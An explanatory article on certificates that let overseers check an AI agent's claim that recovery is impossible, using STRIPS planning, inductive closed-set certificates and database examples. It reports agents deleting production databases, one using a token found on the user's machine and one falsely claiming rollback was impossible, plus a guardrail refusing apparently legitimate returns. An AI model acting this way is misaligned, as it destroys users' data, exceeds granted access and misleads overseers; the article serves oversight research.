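# Checkable certificates that an AI agent has entered an unrecoverable situation

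## What a certificate of no recovery is

A certificate of no recovery is data that accompanies a report that nothing can now be done to get back to safety. It lets someone else confirm the report by running their own checker, a small program that accepts or rejects certificates. The report may come from an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, or from a solver, a search program working for the agent. The overseer is the person or system that must decide whether to believe the report. Without a certificate, the overseer has only a verdict, an answer with nothing to check. Most of the methods come from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, where researchers have built and measured certificates for tasks that have no solution. Using them to oversee AI agents is mostly a proposal, and largely untested.

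In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nothing in the running system was supposed to change, and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin says the agent told him a rollback was impossible in this case because all versions of the database were gone. The rollback worked, and Lemkin got the data back.

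Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. Someone reading the answer couldn't tell which. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's word. Checking was easy in this case because he could try the rollback. Checking is harder when there are thousands of things to try, or when a failed attempt does further damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. These measures help prevent or undo a deletion, but they don't help a user check a report that a deletion is final.

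Believing a false report that recovery is impossible can also make it true. According to Replit's current documentation, each production database has a continuous history that goes back seven days by default. A customer on the default settings who believed the report and didn't check it for eight days might then find that the data could no longer be recovered.

### Planning tasks and recovery plans

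Whether a recovery exists is a question about sequences of actions. Planning researchers can express such questions in STRIPS, a compact notation named after a 1971 problem solver. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) uses a version in which a planning task has four parts, Π = ⟨V, A, I, G⟩. V is a finite set of true-or-false variables, A is a finite set of actions, I is the starting state and G is the goal.

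A state is the set of variables that are currently true, and all other variables are false. The goal G is also a set of variables, and a state s is a goal state if it contains all of them (G ⊆ s). For an overseer, the goal states are the ones that count as safe.

Each action a has three sets attached to it: preconditions pre(a), add effects add(a) and delete effects del(a). The action is applicable in s if all its preconditions are true there, that is, if pre(a) ⊆ s. Applying it gives the new state

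s[a] = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words: take out the delete effects, put in the add effects, leave everything else alone.

A toy version of the database problem needs four variables. *Snapshot* means that an old copy of the data exists, *data* that the live database holds the records, and *running* and *stopped* describe the application. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
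|---|---|---|---|
| stop | running | stopped | running |
| restore | snapshot, stopped | data | nothing |
| start | stopped | running | stopped |
| purge | snapshot | nothing | snapshot |

Just after the deletion, the state is {snapshot, running} and the goal is {data, running}. The action *stop* is applicable because its one precondition, *running*, is in the state. It removes *running* and adds *stopped*, which gives {snapshot, stopped}. This makes *restore* applicable, which leads to {snapshot, stopped, data}. Finally, *start* leads to {snapshot, running, data}, which contains both goal variables.

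The sequence *stop, restore, start* is a recovery plan because every action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state is safe. A state is unrecoverable if no recovery plan starts from it. Planning papers call such a state unsolvable, or a dead end. For example, running *purge* first changes the state to {running}, which is unrecoverable.

Under this definition, whether a state is unrecoverable depends on how the task is written. Removing *restore* from the table makes {snapshot, running} unrecoverable too, although nothing in the world has changed. Similarly, an agent that does not know about a rollback function may reason correctly from an incomplete list of actions and still be wrong about whether the database can be recovered.

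### Why a denial is harder to check than a plan

A valid recovery plan proves that recovery is possible. To verify a plan, the checker applies its actions one at a time from the current state and checks the final state, which takes time polynomial in the size of the plan and the task. The check is the same no matter who wrote the plan or how, so it works even if the plan comes from a dishonest agent.

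"No plan exists" covers every possible sequence of actions, however long. From {running}, an agent can stop and start the application forever, so no number of failed attempts can prove the claim. Proving it requires an argument about states. In this example, only *restore* adds *data*, *restore* needs *snapshot*, and no action adds *snapshot*. The actions can therefore only move between {running} and {stopped}, and neither is a goal state.

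Realistic tasks have too many states to list like this. A task with n variables has 2ⁿ states, so the toy task has 16 and a task with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A usable certificate has to cover huge numbers of states in a short text, for instance by describing a closed set, which is a set of states that no action leaves. However, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that for most planning formalisms of interest, such certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

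### Wrong verdicts from working planners

Planners, the solvers used in automated planning, have traditionally printed a plan when they find one and some variation of "no solution found" when they do not. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) says that users given the second answer "currently have no choice but to trust the planner blindly". *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) lists software bugs, hardware faults and malice as possible causes of a wrong answer.

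Bugs have occurred even in a well-regarded planner. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, found Madagascar reporting that no plan existed when one did. Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, list a version of Madagascar among the distinguished entries in the 2014 planning competition.

Like some other planners, Madagascar searches for plans with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. The planner picks a maximum number of steps, the horizon h, and writes a formula that should be satisfiable exactly when a plan within h steps exists. If the SAT solver finds no solution, the planner tries a larger h. The results are reliable only if the task is translated into the formula correctly. Abdulaziz and Kurz wrote their own translator and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant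 that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The program has about 1,200 lines and the proof about 17,500.

They then ran both translators on competition tasks, with horizons from 2 to 100 and with computed upper bounds on plan length, and gave the formulas to the same SAT solver. In at least 24 tasks, from variants of the Rovers and PARCPrinter benchmark families, Madagascar's formula had no solution although a plan within the horizon existed. Some of its constraints on which actions may share a time step excluded combinations that were allowed, and this ruled out valid plans.

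These ruled out only plans up to a given length, so a user who kept raising the horizon might still have found a longer one. That possibility is some help in a benchmark, but less when the recovery has a deadline.

The 2016 Unsolvability International Planning Competition penalised false claims of unsolvability. Planners had to print "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown" and earned points only for unsolvable tasks that they identified correctly. The organisers mixed in solvable tasks to deter entrants from submitting planners that answered "unsolvable" whenever a task seemed too hard, and a single false "unsolvable" disqualified a planner from that whole domain (a family of related tasks). Such a penalty works only if someone can find out the right answer, which an overseer in the middle of an incident usually can't do. Eriksson recounts that from 2016 the SAT competitions instead required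 a certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer, in all tracks.

### Certifying algorithms

The general idea behind that rule is the certifying algorithm. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys such algorithms and gives a theory of them. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust that y is correct. A certifying program also returns a witness w. A checker takes x, y and w, and accepts only if w proves that y is the correct output for x. If the checker rejects, either the answer or the witness is wrong, and the user discards the answer without having to find out which.

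Their introductory example uses a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. The problem is to decide whether every point can be coloured red or green so that each line joins points of different colours. If so, the witness is the colouring, and the checker looks at each line once. If not, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate along a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The checker confirms that the loop closes, that its length is odd and that all its lines are in the graph.

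The "no" case resembles the overseer's problem because a single odd loop rules out all of the exponentially many possible colourings. The user has to understand why an odd loop makes a colouring impossible, but doesn't need to know that every uncolourable graph contains one, or how the program found it. The program can therefore be arbitrarily complicated, or even use a mistaken algorithm, and the checker will still catch any wrong answer. Proof-carrying code, a technique for running software from untrusted sources, depends on the same division of labour.

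LEDA, a library of algorithms, included a test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, reports that this test contained an error discovered only after years of intensive use. According to McConnell and colleagues, a bug in this part of the library led its developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, to adopt certification as a design principle.

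In their conference tutorial *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2020) place certificates between two other ways to gain trust in a program. Tests cover some inputs that the developer chose in advance. A machine-checked proof of the whole program covers all inputs but takes a great deal of work. A certificate covers each input as it occurs. Their example is an internet provider that wants to build antenna towers. The supplier insists on a minimum number and shows a tool that prints "unsolvable" for any smaller number. The provider can trust the supplier's tool or demand a guarantee. An overseer who receives an agent's report has the same choice. The overseer urgently needs to know whether the agent is right about the reported state, and rarely needs to know that it is right in general.

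### What a useful certificate must offer

The 2017 paper by Eriksson and colleagues gives four criteria for a good certificate format: completeness, efficient generation, efficient verification and generality. Soundness is a fifth criterion. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) defines each of the five for certificates that a plan is optimal, and credits the list to Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson. The same criteria apply directly to claims that no plan exists.

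Soundness means that if the checker accepts a certificate, the task has no plan. This must hold for the original task, not just for the formula it is translated into. The Madagascar case shows how easily this can fail. The SAT solver correctly reported that the faulty formulas had no solution, and a SAT checker would have accepted a valid certificate for each answer, even though the original tasks had plans. Abdulaziz and Kurz close this gap by combining their verified translator with a verified checker for SAT certificates.

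The certificate format must also be complete, meaning that every unrecoverable state has a certificate the checker accepts. Without this requirement, a checker that rejects everything would qualify, because it is sound, even though it is useless. Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but the agent may lack the time or skill to find it, so an overseer who receives none cannot tell from its absence whether a recovery exists.

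Generation is efficient if a solver can produce the certificate with at most polynomial work beyond its normal run. Checking is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. A check that meets this condition can still be slow, because the certificate may be very large. Eriksson accepts certificates of exponential size and limits them only through the generation criterion, which ties their length to the work the solver did anyway.

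Generality means that many different solvers can produce certificates in the same format. Eriksson points out that a format made for one particular solver may burden that solver less. For an overseer, generality seems worth the extra burden, since agents and solvers change often and a general format lets the checker stay the same. It also justifies more effort on that one checker, which can have bugs. Bugs have occurred even in programs that check plans, which is an easy job. When Abdulaziz and Lammich built a formally proved plan checker in 2018, they found that VAL and INVAL, the two checkers in routine use, both contained errors that showed up only in very rare cases.

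## Stating the claim: which recovery, by whose actions

A checker can confirm only a precise claim, and "nothing can be done" is too vague. An agent may mean that it cannot recover using its own tools, while the overseer takes it to mean that nobody can help. Before asking for a certificate, the overseer has to decide what would count as a recovery, who may carry it out, and what resources it may use.

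### A database with a lost key

A slightly larger database example shows how much depends on these choices. It has four variables. *Live* means that the live database holds the records, *snap* that an encrypted snapshot of them exists, *key* that the key to the snapshot is at hand, and *svc* that the service is running for customers. There are six actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
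|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot | live | snap | nothing |
| restore | snap, key | live | nothing |
| start | live | svc | nothing |
| wipe | live | nothing | live, svc |
| rotate | key | nothing | key |
| drop | snap | nothing | snap |

The action *rotate* replaces the key without keeping the old one. The goal is {live, svc}. The current state is {snap}, which means the snapshot still exists but nobody can open it.

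Only *drop* is applicable in {snap}, and it leads to the empty state, where no action is applicable. The two states form a closed set and neither contains the goal, so {snap} is unrecoverable.

Now suppose the company hosting the database keeps a spare copy of the key. There is then a seventh action, *escrow*, which has no preconditions and adds *key*. From {snap}, *escrow* leads to {snap, key}, *restore* then leads to {live, snap, key}, and *start* leads to {live, snap, key, svc}, which contains the goal. The proof about the first six actions is still valid, but the database is recoverable.

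### What counts as safe

If the overseer only wants the encrypted records to survive until someone finds the key, the weaker goal {snap} is enough. The current state already meets it, so no recovery is needed. A stronger goal can make recovery impossible. Suppose the overseer also requires that no outsider has seen the records, and adds a variable *private* to represent this. After a leak, *private* is false and no action makes it true again, so no plan can reach the goal.

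"Back to how things were" is ambiguous too. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what undo procedures for agents' tools restore. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. In all four variants of the test file, putting back the saved copy restored the original exactly but erased the other person's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file alone for someone to sort out. An overseer who wants the original file can recover it in all of these cases, but one who also wants to keep the later work has no automatic procedure when both edits touch the same line.

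In another test, creating and then deleting a database table left an empty internal table behind. An agent could truthfully report that deleting the table does not restore the exact original state, although few overseers would mind.

Recovery may also require staying safe, not just reaching a safe state once. If a scheduled job wipes the database every night, the staff can restore it every morning but can't keep it running. The claim "we cannot stay safe forever" is then true, even though the staff can reach safety. Proving it requires a different kind of certificate that treats the scheduled job as an opponent. Similarly, recovery may be impossible within a budget or before a deadline but possible without that limit, so a proof of the limited claim has to track the cost or time. The database example uses the simplest definition of recovery, which is reaching {live, svc} once, at any cost.

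### Whose actions count

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume, the virtual disk that held the database. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable on screen.

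Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups. However, Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters such as hardware failure, even for customers who have set up none, and it recovered the data. A claim that the database was unrecoverable could therefore have been true if it covered only the agent's actions, but would have been false if it covered everyone involved, including Railway.

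A vendor can rescue a customer's data only under certain conditions. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, cited the PocketOS case and asked for the same help after a database command had erased the company's bookings and financial records. The reply marked as the solution explained that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. Here the volume was intact, and Railway could not roll back a valid database command. The data might still have been recoverable without Railway's help, because the customer had copied the database files before any restart and was trying to rebuild the records from the write-ahead log, which lists each change to the database. The thread closed before the outcome was known.

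A planning task does not record who performs each action, so the overseer specifies whose actions count by choosing which actions to list. With the six actions in the table, the claim covers the customer and its agent. Adding *escrow* extends the claim to the host and treats all three as a single planner who could use any of their listed actions.

### Which modelling mistakes matter

As the escrow case illustrates, a proof that recovery is impossible is sound only if the model includes every recovery action that really exists. If the model contains all the actions in a real recovery plan, the plan also works in the model, and a sound checker will reject any certificate that recovery is impossible. If the model omits one of those actions, as it omitted *escrow*, a valid certificate can support a false report.

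The model's actions need not be exact copies of the real ones, as long as they are at least as generous. Take a real action a and its version in the model, a′, with

pre(a′) ⊆ pre(a), add(a′) ⊇ add(a), del(a′) ⊆ del(a)

Let the model's starting state contain every variable that is really true, and let its goal ask for no more than the real goal. If a real state s is contained in a model state s′, then a′ is applicable in s′ whenever a is applicable in s, and

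(s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a) ⊆ (s′ ∖ del(a′)) ∪ add(a′)

The model's state therefore contains the real state after every step. When a real plan reaches its goal, the corresponding plan in the model does too, so if the model has no plan that reaches the goal, no real plan exists.

A proof that recovery is possible has the opposite needs, because a plan that uses an imaginary action will fail when someone tries it:

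| Mistake in the model | Can it support a false "no recovery exists"? | Can it support a plan that fails in reality? |
|---|---|---|
| A real action is missing | yes | no |
| An imaginary action is included | no | yes |
| An action lacks a real precondition | no | yes |
| An action has a needless precondition | yes | no |
| An action lacks a real delete effect | no | yes |
| The starting state lacks a true fact | yes | no |
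| The goal asks for more than the overseer needs | yes | no |

For example, forgetting that *rotate* destroys the key can't make a proof of no recovery wrong, but forgetting that an engineer has the key in a password manager can. The model then starts from {snap} instead of {snap, key}, which has the same effect as leaving out *escrow*.

A proof of safety also shows that an outcome can't be reached, but that outcome is harm. To prove that the company can't lose its records, the model must include every harmful event, including *wipe*, a failing disk, and an agent with a stolen token. Leaving out *escrow* doesn't invalidate that proof, at least if nobody can misuse the spare key. An overseer therefore can't simply reuse a threat model, which lists things that could go wrong and may omit ways to recover. Railway's deletion command would belong in a threat model for PocketOS, but its offsite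 backups could easily be missing. The checker can't detect such a gap because it has only the model to work with, so people have to audit the model's list of events.

### The same rule in games

Game theory has a matching rule for situations with two sides, where one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to prevent it. In an incident, the first player would be everyone trying to recover, and the second would be whatever may get in their way, such as an attacker. A planning task is the special case in which the second player never moves.

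A game can have too many states to analyze, so researchers group the states to form a smaller abstract game. In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan give each player two kinds of move between groups. A *may* move exists if at least one state in the first group has a move into the second, and a *must* move exists only if every state in the first group does. A player who can win using only must moves, even when the opponent can use any may move, also wins the original game. The analysis therefore has three possible outcomes: player 1 surely wins, player 2 surely wins, or the abstract game is too coarse to decide.

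An overseer could sort recovery actions in the same way, into confirmed and merely conceivable ones. If a plan exists using only the confirmed actions, recovery is possible. If no plan exists even with the merely conceivable actions added, recovery is impossible. In the database example, if *escrow* is conceivable but unconfirmed, the answer is "unknown", and the plan *escrow, restore, start* shows the overseer that it needs to find out whether the host has a copy of the key. The list of conceivable actions must have some limit, because if it included an action that restores any database from nothing, no database could ever be proved lost.

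*Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) states the rule in terms of winning regions. A player's winning region W is the set of states from which that player can force a win. The method builds one abstract game that over-approximates the player's moves and under-approximates the opponent's, and a second game that does the reverse. Translated back into real states, the regions satisfy

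W(under) ⊆ W(real) ⊆ W(over)

Outside W(over), the player is certain to lose. For an overseer, that is the region where a report of no recovery is justified.

A proof that recovery is impossible may give the opponent only the moves that the opponent certainly has. If the proof assumes an attacker who blocks every attempt, it doesn't show that recovery is impossible when there is no attacker.

It is unclear how often such a coarse model settles anything. In the paper's tests, the program used the lost region to discard states before solving the full game. With this step alone, it solved 4 of 33 test games within 30 minutes, while the solver it was built on solved 3. The additional game, about a robot repair task, took 51 seconds. These games are for designing control software, so the results are weak evidence of how an incident model would fare.

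### Claims about a state and claims about a plan

So far the claim has been that no recovery plan starts from the state {snap}. An overseer reviewing an agent's log, or a plan the agent has not yet carried out, instead wants to know the first step after which no recovery exists.

Suppose the agent starts in {live, key, svc} and its plan is *snapshot, wipe, rotate*:

| Step | State after it | Recovery plan from there |
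|---|---|---|
| snapshot | {live, snap, key, svc} | none needed |
| wipe | {snap, key} | restore, start |
| rotate | {snap} | none exists |

The point of no return is *rotate*, although someone reading the log would probably blame *wipe*. If the agent rotates the key before wiping the database, it ends in the same state, but *wipe* is the point of no return. The point of no return depends on the order of the steps, so a fixed list of dangerous actions can't identify it. It also depends on who may help. With *escrow* in the model, neither order has a point of no return, but a fourth step, *drop*, would be one.

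A solver can find the step by binary search, without testing every state, because every state after an unrecoverable one in a plan is also unrecoverable. If a later state had a recovery plan, the agent could recover from the earlier state by continuing to the later one and then following that recovery plan. The solver tests the state in the middle of the plan, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. For a plan of 1,000 steps that starts in a recoverable state and ends in an unrecoverable one, this takes at most 10 tests.

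The agent shows that step k is the point of no return by supplying a recovery plan from the state before that step and a certificate that no recovery is possible from the state after it. The overseer's checker computes both states by applying the agent's steps, then checks the plan and the certificate.

If the claim is "no recovery within five steps" and the budget resets at each state, recovery may take too many steps from one state but fit the budget from the next, which is a step closer to safety. Binary search is valid again if the agent's own steps also count against the budget.

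### Building the action list

Planning researchers have long studied whether actions can be undone, and their work is a natural starting point for the list of recovery actions. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) calls an action uniformly reversible in a set of states if one fixed sequence, the reverse plan, undoes it in all of them. In the database example, *wipe* leads to {snap, key} from both {live, snap, key} and {live, snap, key, svc}. Returning to the first state takes *restore*, and returning to the second takes *restore, start*, so *wipe* can be undone in both states but no single reverse plan works for both. Deciding whether an action has a reverse plan of polynomial length that works in every state is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

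An agent can sometimes recover from an action that it cannot undo. Nothing in the six-action model undoes *rotate*, for example, but an agent that rotates the key while the database is live and running is still safe. The point of no return, however, is always a step that the agent cannot undo, because otherwise the agent could return to the previous state and recover from there. Reliable labels showing which steps can be undone would therefore narrow the search for the point of no return to the steps that cannot.

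Several groups proposed such labels for AI agents in 2026. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible ones have an exact inverse. Compensable ones have only a remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, and irreversible ones have no remedy at an acceptable cost. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has similar categories for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and its rollback dialog marks effects the system cannot undo automatically.

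Zhai and colleagues use their classes to handle a user who changes the request halfway through a task. Their program looks for the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and rolls back to just before it. Over 144 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and wasted 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17 and wasted 11.41 steps. The tools were simulated and already labeled with their classes, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can label real tools correctly.

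Waghmare and Sufi did try to label real ones. Their Reversibility Classes have five levels:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent. |
| R1 | The agent can put back the exact earlier state. |
| R2 | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost. |
| R3 | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse or compensate for the effect, as when private data has leaked. |

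R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can write it back without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to label 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, and gave 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the original labels and 67 were higher. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, since the review was not independent, but this much disagreement makes the labels a weak basis for a proof.

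Their recovery tests show how much a label depends on circumstances. They had labelled saving a commit in the version-control program Git as R1, but the documented undo lost the record of an unfinished merge. A tool that writes to a database had the label R4, but when the experimenters saved the old values first, a reverse update restored them. The scheme lets a deployment lower the class of such an action if it confirms before the call that it has a saved copy.

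POLAR, a system that blocks risky tool calls, looks for the recovery itself. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person write down, for each tool that changes something, which other tools reverse it or compensate for it, and under what conditions. Before such a call, the program searches these entries for a sequence that would undo it. Each step u of the sequence π gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

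φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

A remedy with a confidence weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. This is below the threshold of 0.80, so POLAR refuses the call.

On simulated customer-service tasks, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of six did worse on retail tasks, where POLAR often refused returns and exchanges. Some of the refused requests may have been legitimate, but the logs do not record how many. A simpler version accepted only exact inverses. The airline list has none, yet this version gained about as much on airline tasks as the full system did in the same tests, so the benefit may come from refusing nearly every change. Kang and colleagues note that an undo sequence found by POLAR does not prove that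 recovery will succeed.

Both systems decide whether to let an agent act, so it is cautious for them to assume that an action has no undo. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats unknown tools as R4, and POLAR refuses a call when its list contains no inverse. The same assumption can make a proof of no recovery wrong, because it leaves out recovery actions that may exist. For example, POLAR blocked many changes to flight reservations because its list had no inverse for them, but an airline employee might have been able to reverse those changes if made.

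An overseer can still use this work by collecting the recovery routes behind the labels and ignoring the verdicts. R3 is probably the most useful class because it covers recoveries by humans and outside organisations, which an agent's own tool list omits. For R4 and unlabelled actions, the overseer has to ask the vendor what copies it keeps and include any doubtful route until someone rules it out.

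The list also needs a date. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its programming interface so that customers can undo any deletion within 48 hours. A model written before this change would lack the undo action, and a model that includes it needs a variable for whether the 48 hours have passed.

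## Certificates built from closed sets of states

Once the overseer has fixed the current state, the actions and the goal, the agent has something precise to prove. In the database example, a closed set without a goal state was enough to prove that {snap} is unrecoverable. Eriksson and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a certificate format in 2017. An inductive certificate for a state s is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

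1. S contains s.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. No action leads out of S. If t is in S and an action a is applicable in t, then t[a] is in S.

Eriksson and colleagues (2018) illustrate the third condition with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a person pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. A box against an outer wall can move along the wall but never away from it, so the states with the box against that wall form a closed set. If no marked square lies along the wall, the puzzle can no longer be solved.

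A state has an inductive certificate exactly when it is unrecoverable. The proof has two halves.

Suppose first that S meets the three conditions. Every sequence of actions from s starts in S, by condition 1, and stays in S, by condition 3. Its last state is therefore in S and, by condition 2, is not a goal state. So no sequence is a recovery plan, and the format is sound.

Suppose s is unrecoverable, and let R be the set of all states that some sequence of actions reaches from s. R contains s, because the empty sequence reaches it. R contains no goal state, because a sequence that reached one would be a recovery plan. If t is in R and a is applicable in t, then appending a to the sequence that reaches t gives a sequence that reaches t[a], so t[a] is also in R. R therefore meets all three conditions, so every unrecoverable state has a certificate and the format is complete. Nicodemus (2026),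 in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, checked both halves of the proof with the proof assistant Lean 4.

R is the smallest closed set that contains s, so every certificate for s includes it. A certificate may also include states that the agent could never reach, which makes the format practical. If the certificate had to be exactly R, the checker would need to confirm that each state in it is reachable, most obviously by repeating the whole search. Eriksson notes that the search may visit exponentially more states than the description of the set has symbols. A larger set can also have a shorter description than R. Short descriptions do not always exist, but Wang and Abdulaziz report that certificates can be succinct for large classes of classical planning problems.

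### The lost key again

For the state {snap}, the agent could submit the state formula

φ = ¬live ∧ ¬key

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula covers 4 of the 16 states: {}, {snap}, {svc} and {snap, svc}. Only the first two are reachable from {snap}, but leaving out the others would mean adding a third part, ¬svc, to the formula.

The current state {snap} satisfies φ. No goal state does, since every goal state contains *live*. That leaves the six actions:

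| Action | Effect in a state without *live* and *key* | Stays in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| snapshot | not applicable, needs *live* | yes |
| restore | not applicable, needs *key* | yes |
| start | not applicable, needs *live* | yes |
| wipe | not applicable, needs *live* | yes |
| rotate | not applicable, needs *key* | yes |
| drop | removes *snap*, adds nothing | yes |

All the tests succeed, and the checker accepts.

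When the overseer adds the action *escrow*, which supplies the host's spare copy of the key, the first two conditions and the six tests in the table still hold. The test for *escrow* fails, however, because the action leads from {snap} to {snap, key}, which does not satisfy φ. The checker therefore rejects the certificate and can report the action and state where the test failed.

A rejection does not prove that recovery is possible, because another set might still work. The agent could try the larger set ¬live. *Escrow* cannot lead out of this set, but the test for *restore* fails because that action leads from {snap, key} to {live, snap, key}. No set can work here, because the database can be recovered with the plan *escrow, restore, start*. The two failed tests correspond to the first two steps of that plan.

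If someone also deletes the snapshot, a certificate exists even with *escrow* in the model. The formula ¬live ∧ ¬snap passes all seven tests because, although the host can still supply the key, there is nothing left to open with it.

### Testing a formula without listing states

In a task with 300 variables, ¬live ∧ ¬key covers 2²⁹⁸ states. A checker cannot go through them one at a time, so it works on the formulas instead.

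For condition 1 it puts the truth values of the current state into φ and evaluates the result. For condition 2 it tests an entailment. A formula φ entails a formula ψ, written φ ⊨ ψ, if everything that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. A state is outside the goal if at least one goal variable is false there, so the test is

φ ⊨ ¬g₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬gₖ

where g₁ to gₖ are the goal variables and ∨ means "or". In the example this becomes ¬live ∧ ¬key ⊨ ¬live ∨ ¬svc, which holds because the left side already includes ¬live.

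Condition 3 concerns pairs of states, one before an action and one after it. The checker therefore gives every variable v a second copy, v′, for its value afterwards. It then builds a transition formula τ(a) for each action a by joining four groups of conditions with "and":

| Part of τ(a) | For which variables |
|---|---|
| v | those in pre(a) |
| v′ | those in add(a) |
| ¬v′ | those in del(a) but not in add(a) |
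| v ↔ v′ (same value before and after) | those in neither add(a) nor del(a) |

A pair of states satisfies τ(a) exactly when a leads from the first state to the second. The formula φ ∧ τ(a) therefore describes every step that a can take from inside the set. Writing φ′ for φ with each v replaced by v′, the test is

φ ∧ τ(a) ⊨ φ′

For *drop*, the transition formula is

τ(drop) = snap ∧ ¬snap′ ∧ (live ↔ live′) ∧ (key ↔ key′) ∧ (svc ↔ svc′)

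Since φ makes *live* and *key* false, the equivalences make live′ and key′ false too, which is what φ′ requires. For *restore*, τ contains *key* while φ contains ¬key. No pair of states satisfies both, so the entailment holds automatically. This is how the test treats an action that is never applicable in the set. For *escrow*, the transition formula is

τ(escrow) = key′ ∧ (live ↔ live′) ∧ (snap ↔ snap′) ∧ (svc ↔ svc′)

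Here key′ contradicts φ′, and the step from {snap} to {snap, key} is a counterexample.

The checker needs one test per action plus two more, or eight for the original model and nine with *escrow*. In the thesis version, Eriksson reduces the work in each test by making second copies of only the variables that the action changes.

### One formula for many states

Only the first test depends on the current state, so once the checker has accepted φ for {snap}, the other tests also hold for {}, {svc} and {snap, svc}. If another agent later reports that it is stuck in one of those states, the checker only has to evaluate φ there.

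The overseer can also keep the formula when the model changes and repeat only the tests that the change affects. A new action needs one new test. Removing an action, adding a precondition or making the goal stricter can't invalidate the certificate, because none of these changes gives the agent a new way to reach the goal. For example, when Railway added an undo function for deletions, an overseer with a certificate from the day before would have had to test only that function.

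A state that does not satisfy φ may still be unrecoverable. In {key}, for instance, the snapshot is gone, but φ does not cover this state because the key is at hand. The formula ¬live ∧ ¬snap does cover it. Eriksson and colleagues prove that the union of two closed sets is closed, and so is their intersection. An overseer can therefore merge the two formulas into

¬live ∧ (¬snap ∨ ¬key)

which covers six states. In the six-action model these happen to be all the unrecoverable states, as a recovery plan exists from each of the other ten.

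Some planners reuse formulas in a similar way during search. Steinmetz and Hoffmann's *Search and Learn* shows how a planner can learn short descriptions of closed sets, which they call traps, as it searches. A trap may have exits, as long as each one leads to a state that the planner's dead-end detector already recognises as a dead end.

### Why the representation matters

There are few tests, but a single entailment test can be very slow. φ entails ψ exactly when no assignment of truth values satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. Deciding this for arbitrary formulas is the problem SAT solvers work on, and no known method solves it in polynomial time. Eriksson and colleagues therefore require the agent to write φ in one of three restricted forms for which the tests are fast.

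A BDD, or binary decision diagram, is a graph in which each node stands for one variable. To evaluate a state, the checker starts at the top and follows the "true" or "false" branch at each node until it reaches one of two end points, which gives the answer. The other two forms, Horn and 2-CNF formulas, are lists of clauses that must all hold. A clause joins variables and negated variables with "or". Each clause has at most one variable that is not negated in a Horn formula, and at most two variables, negated or not, in a 2-CNF formula.

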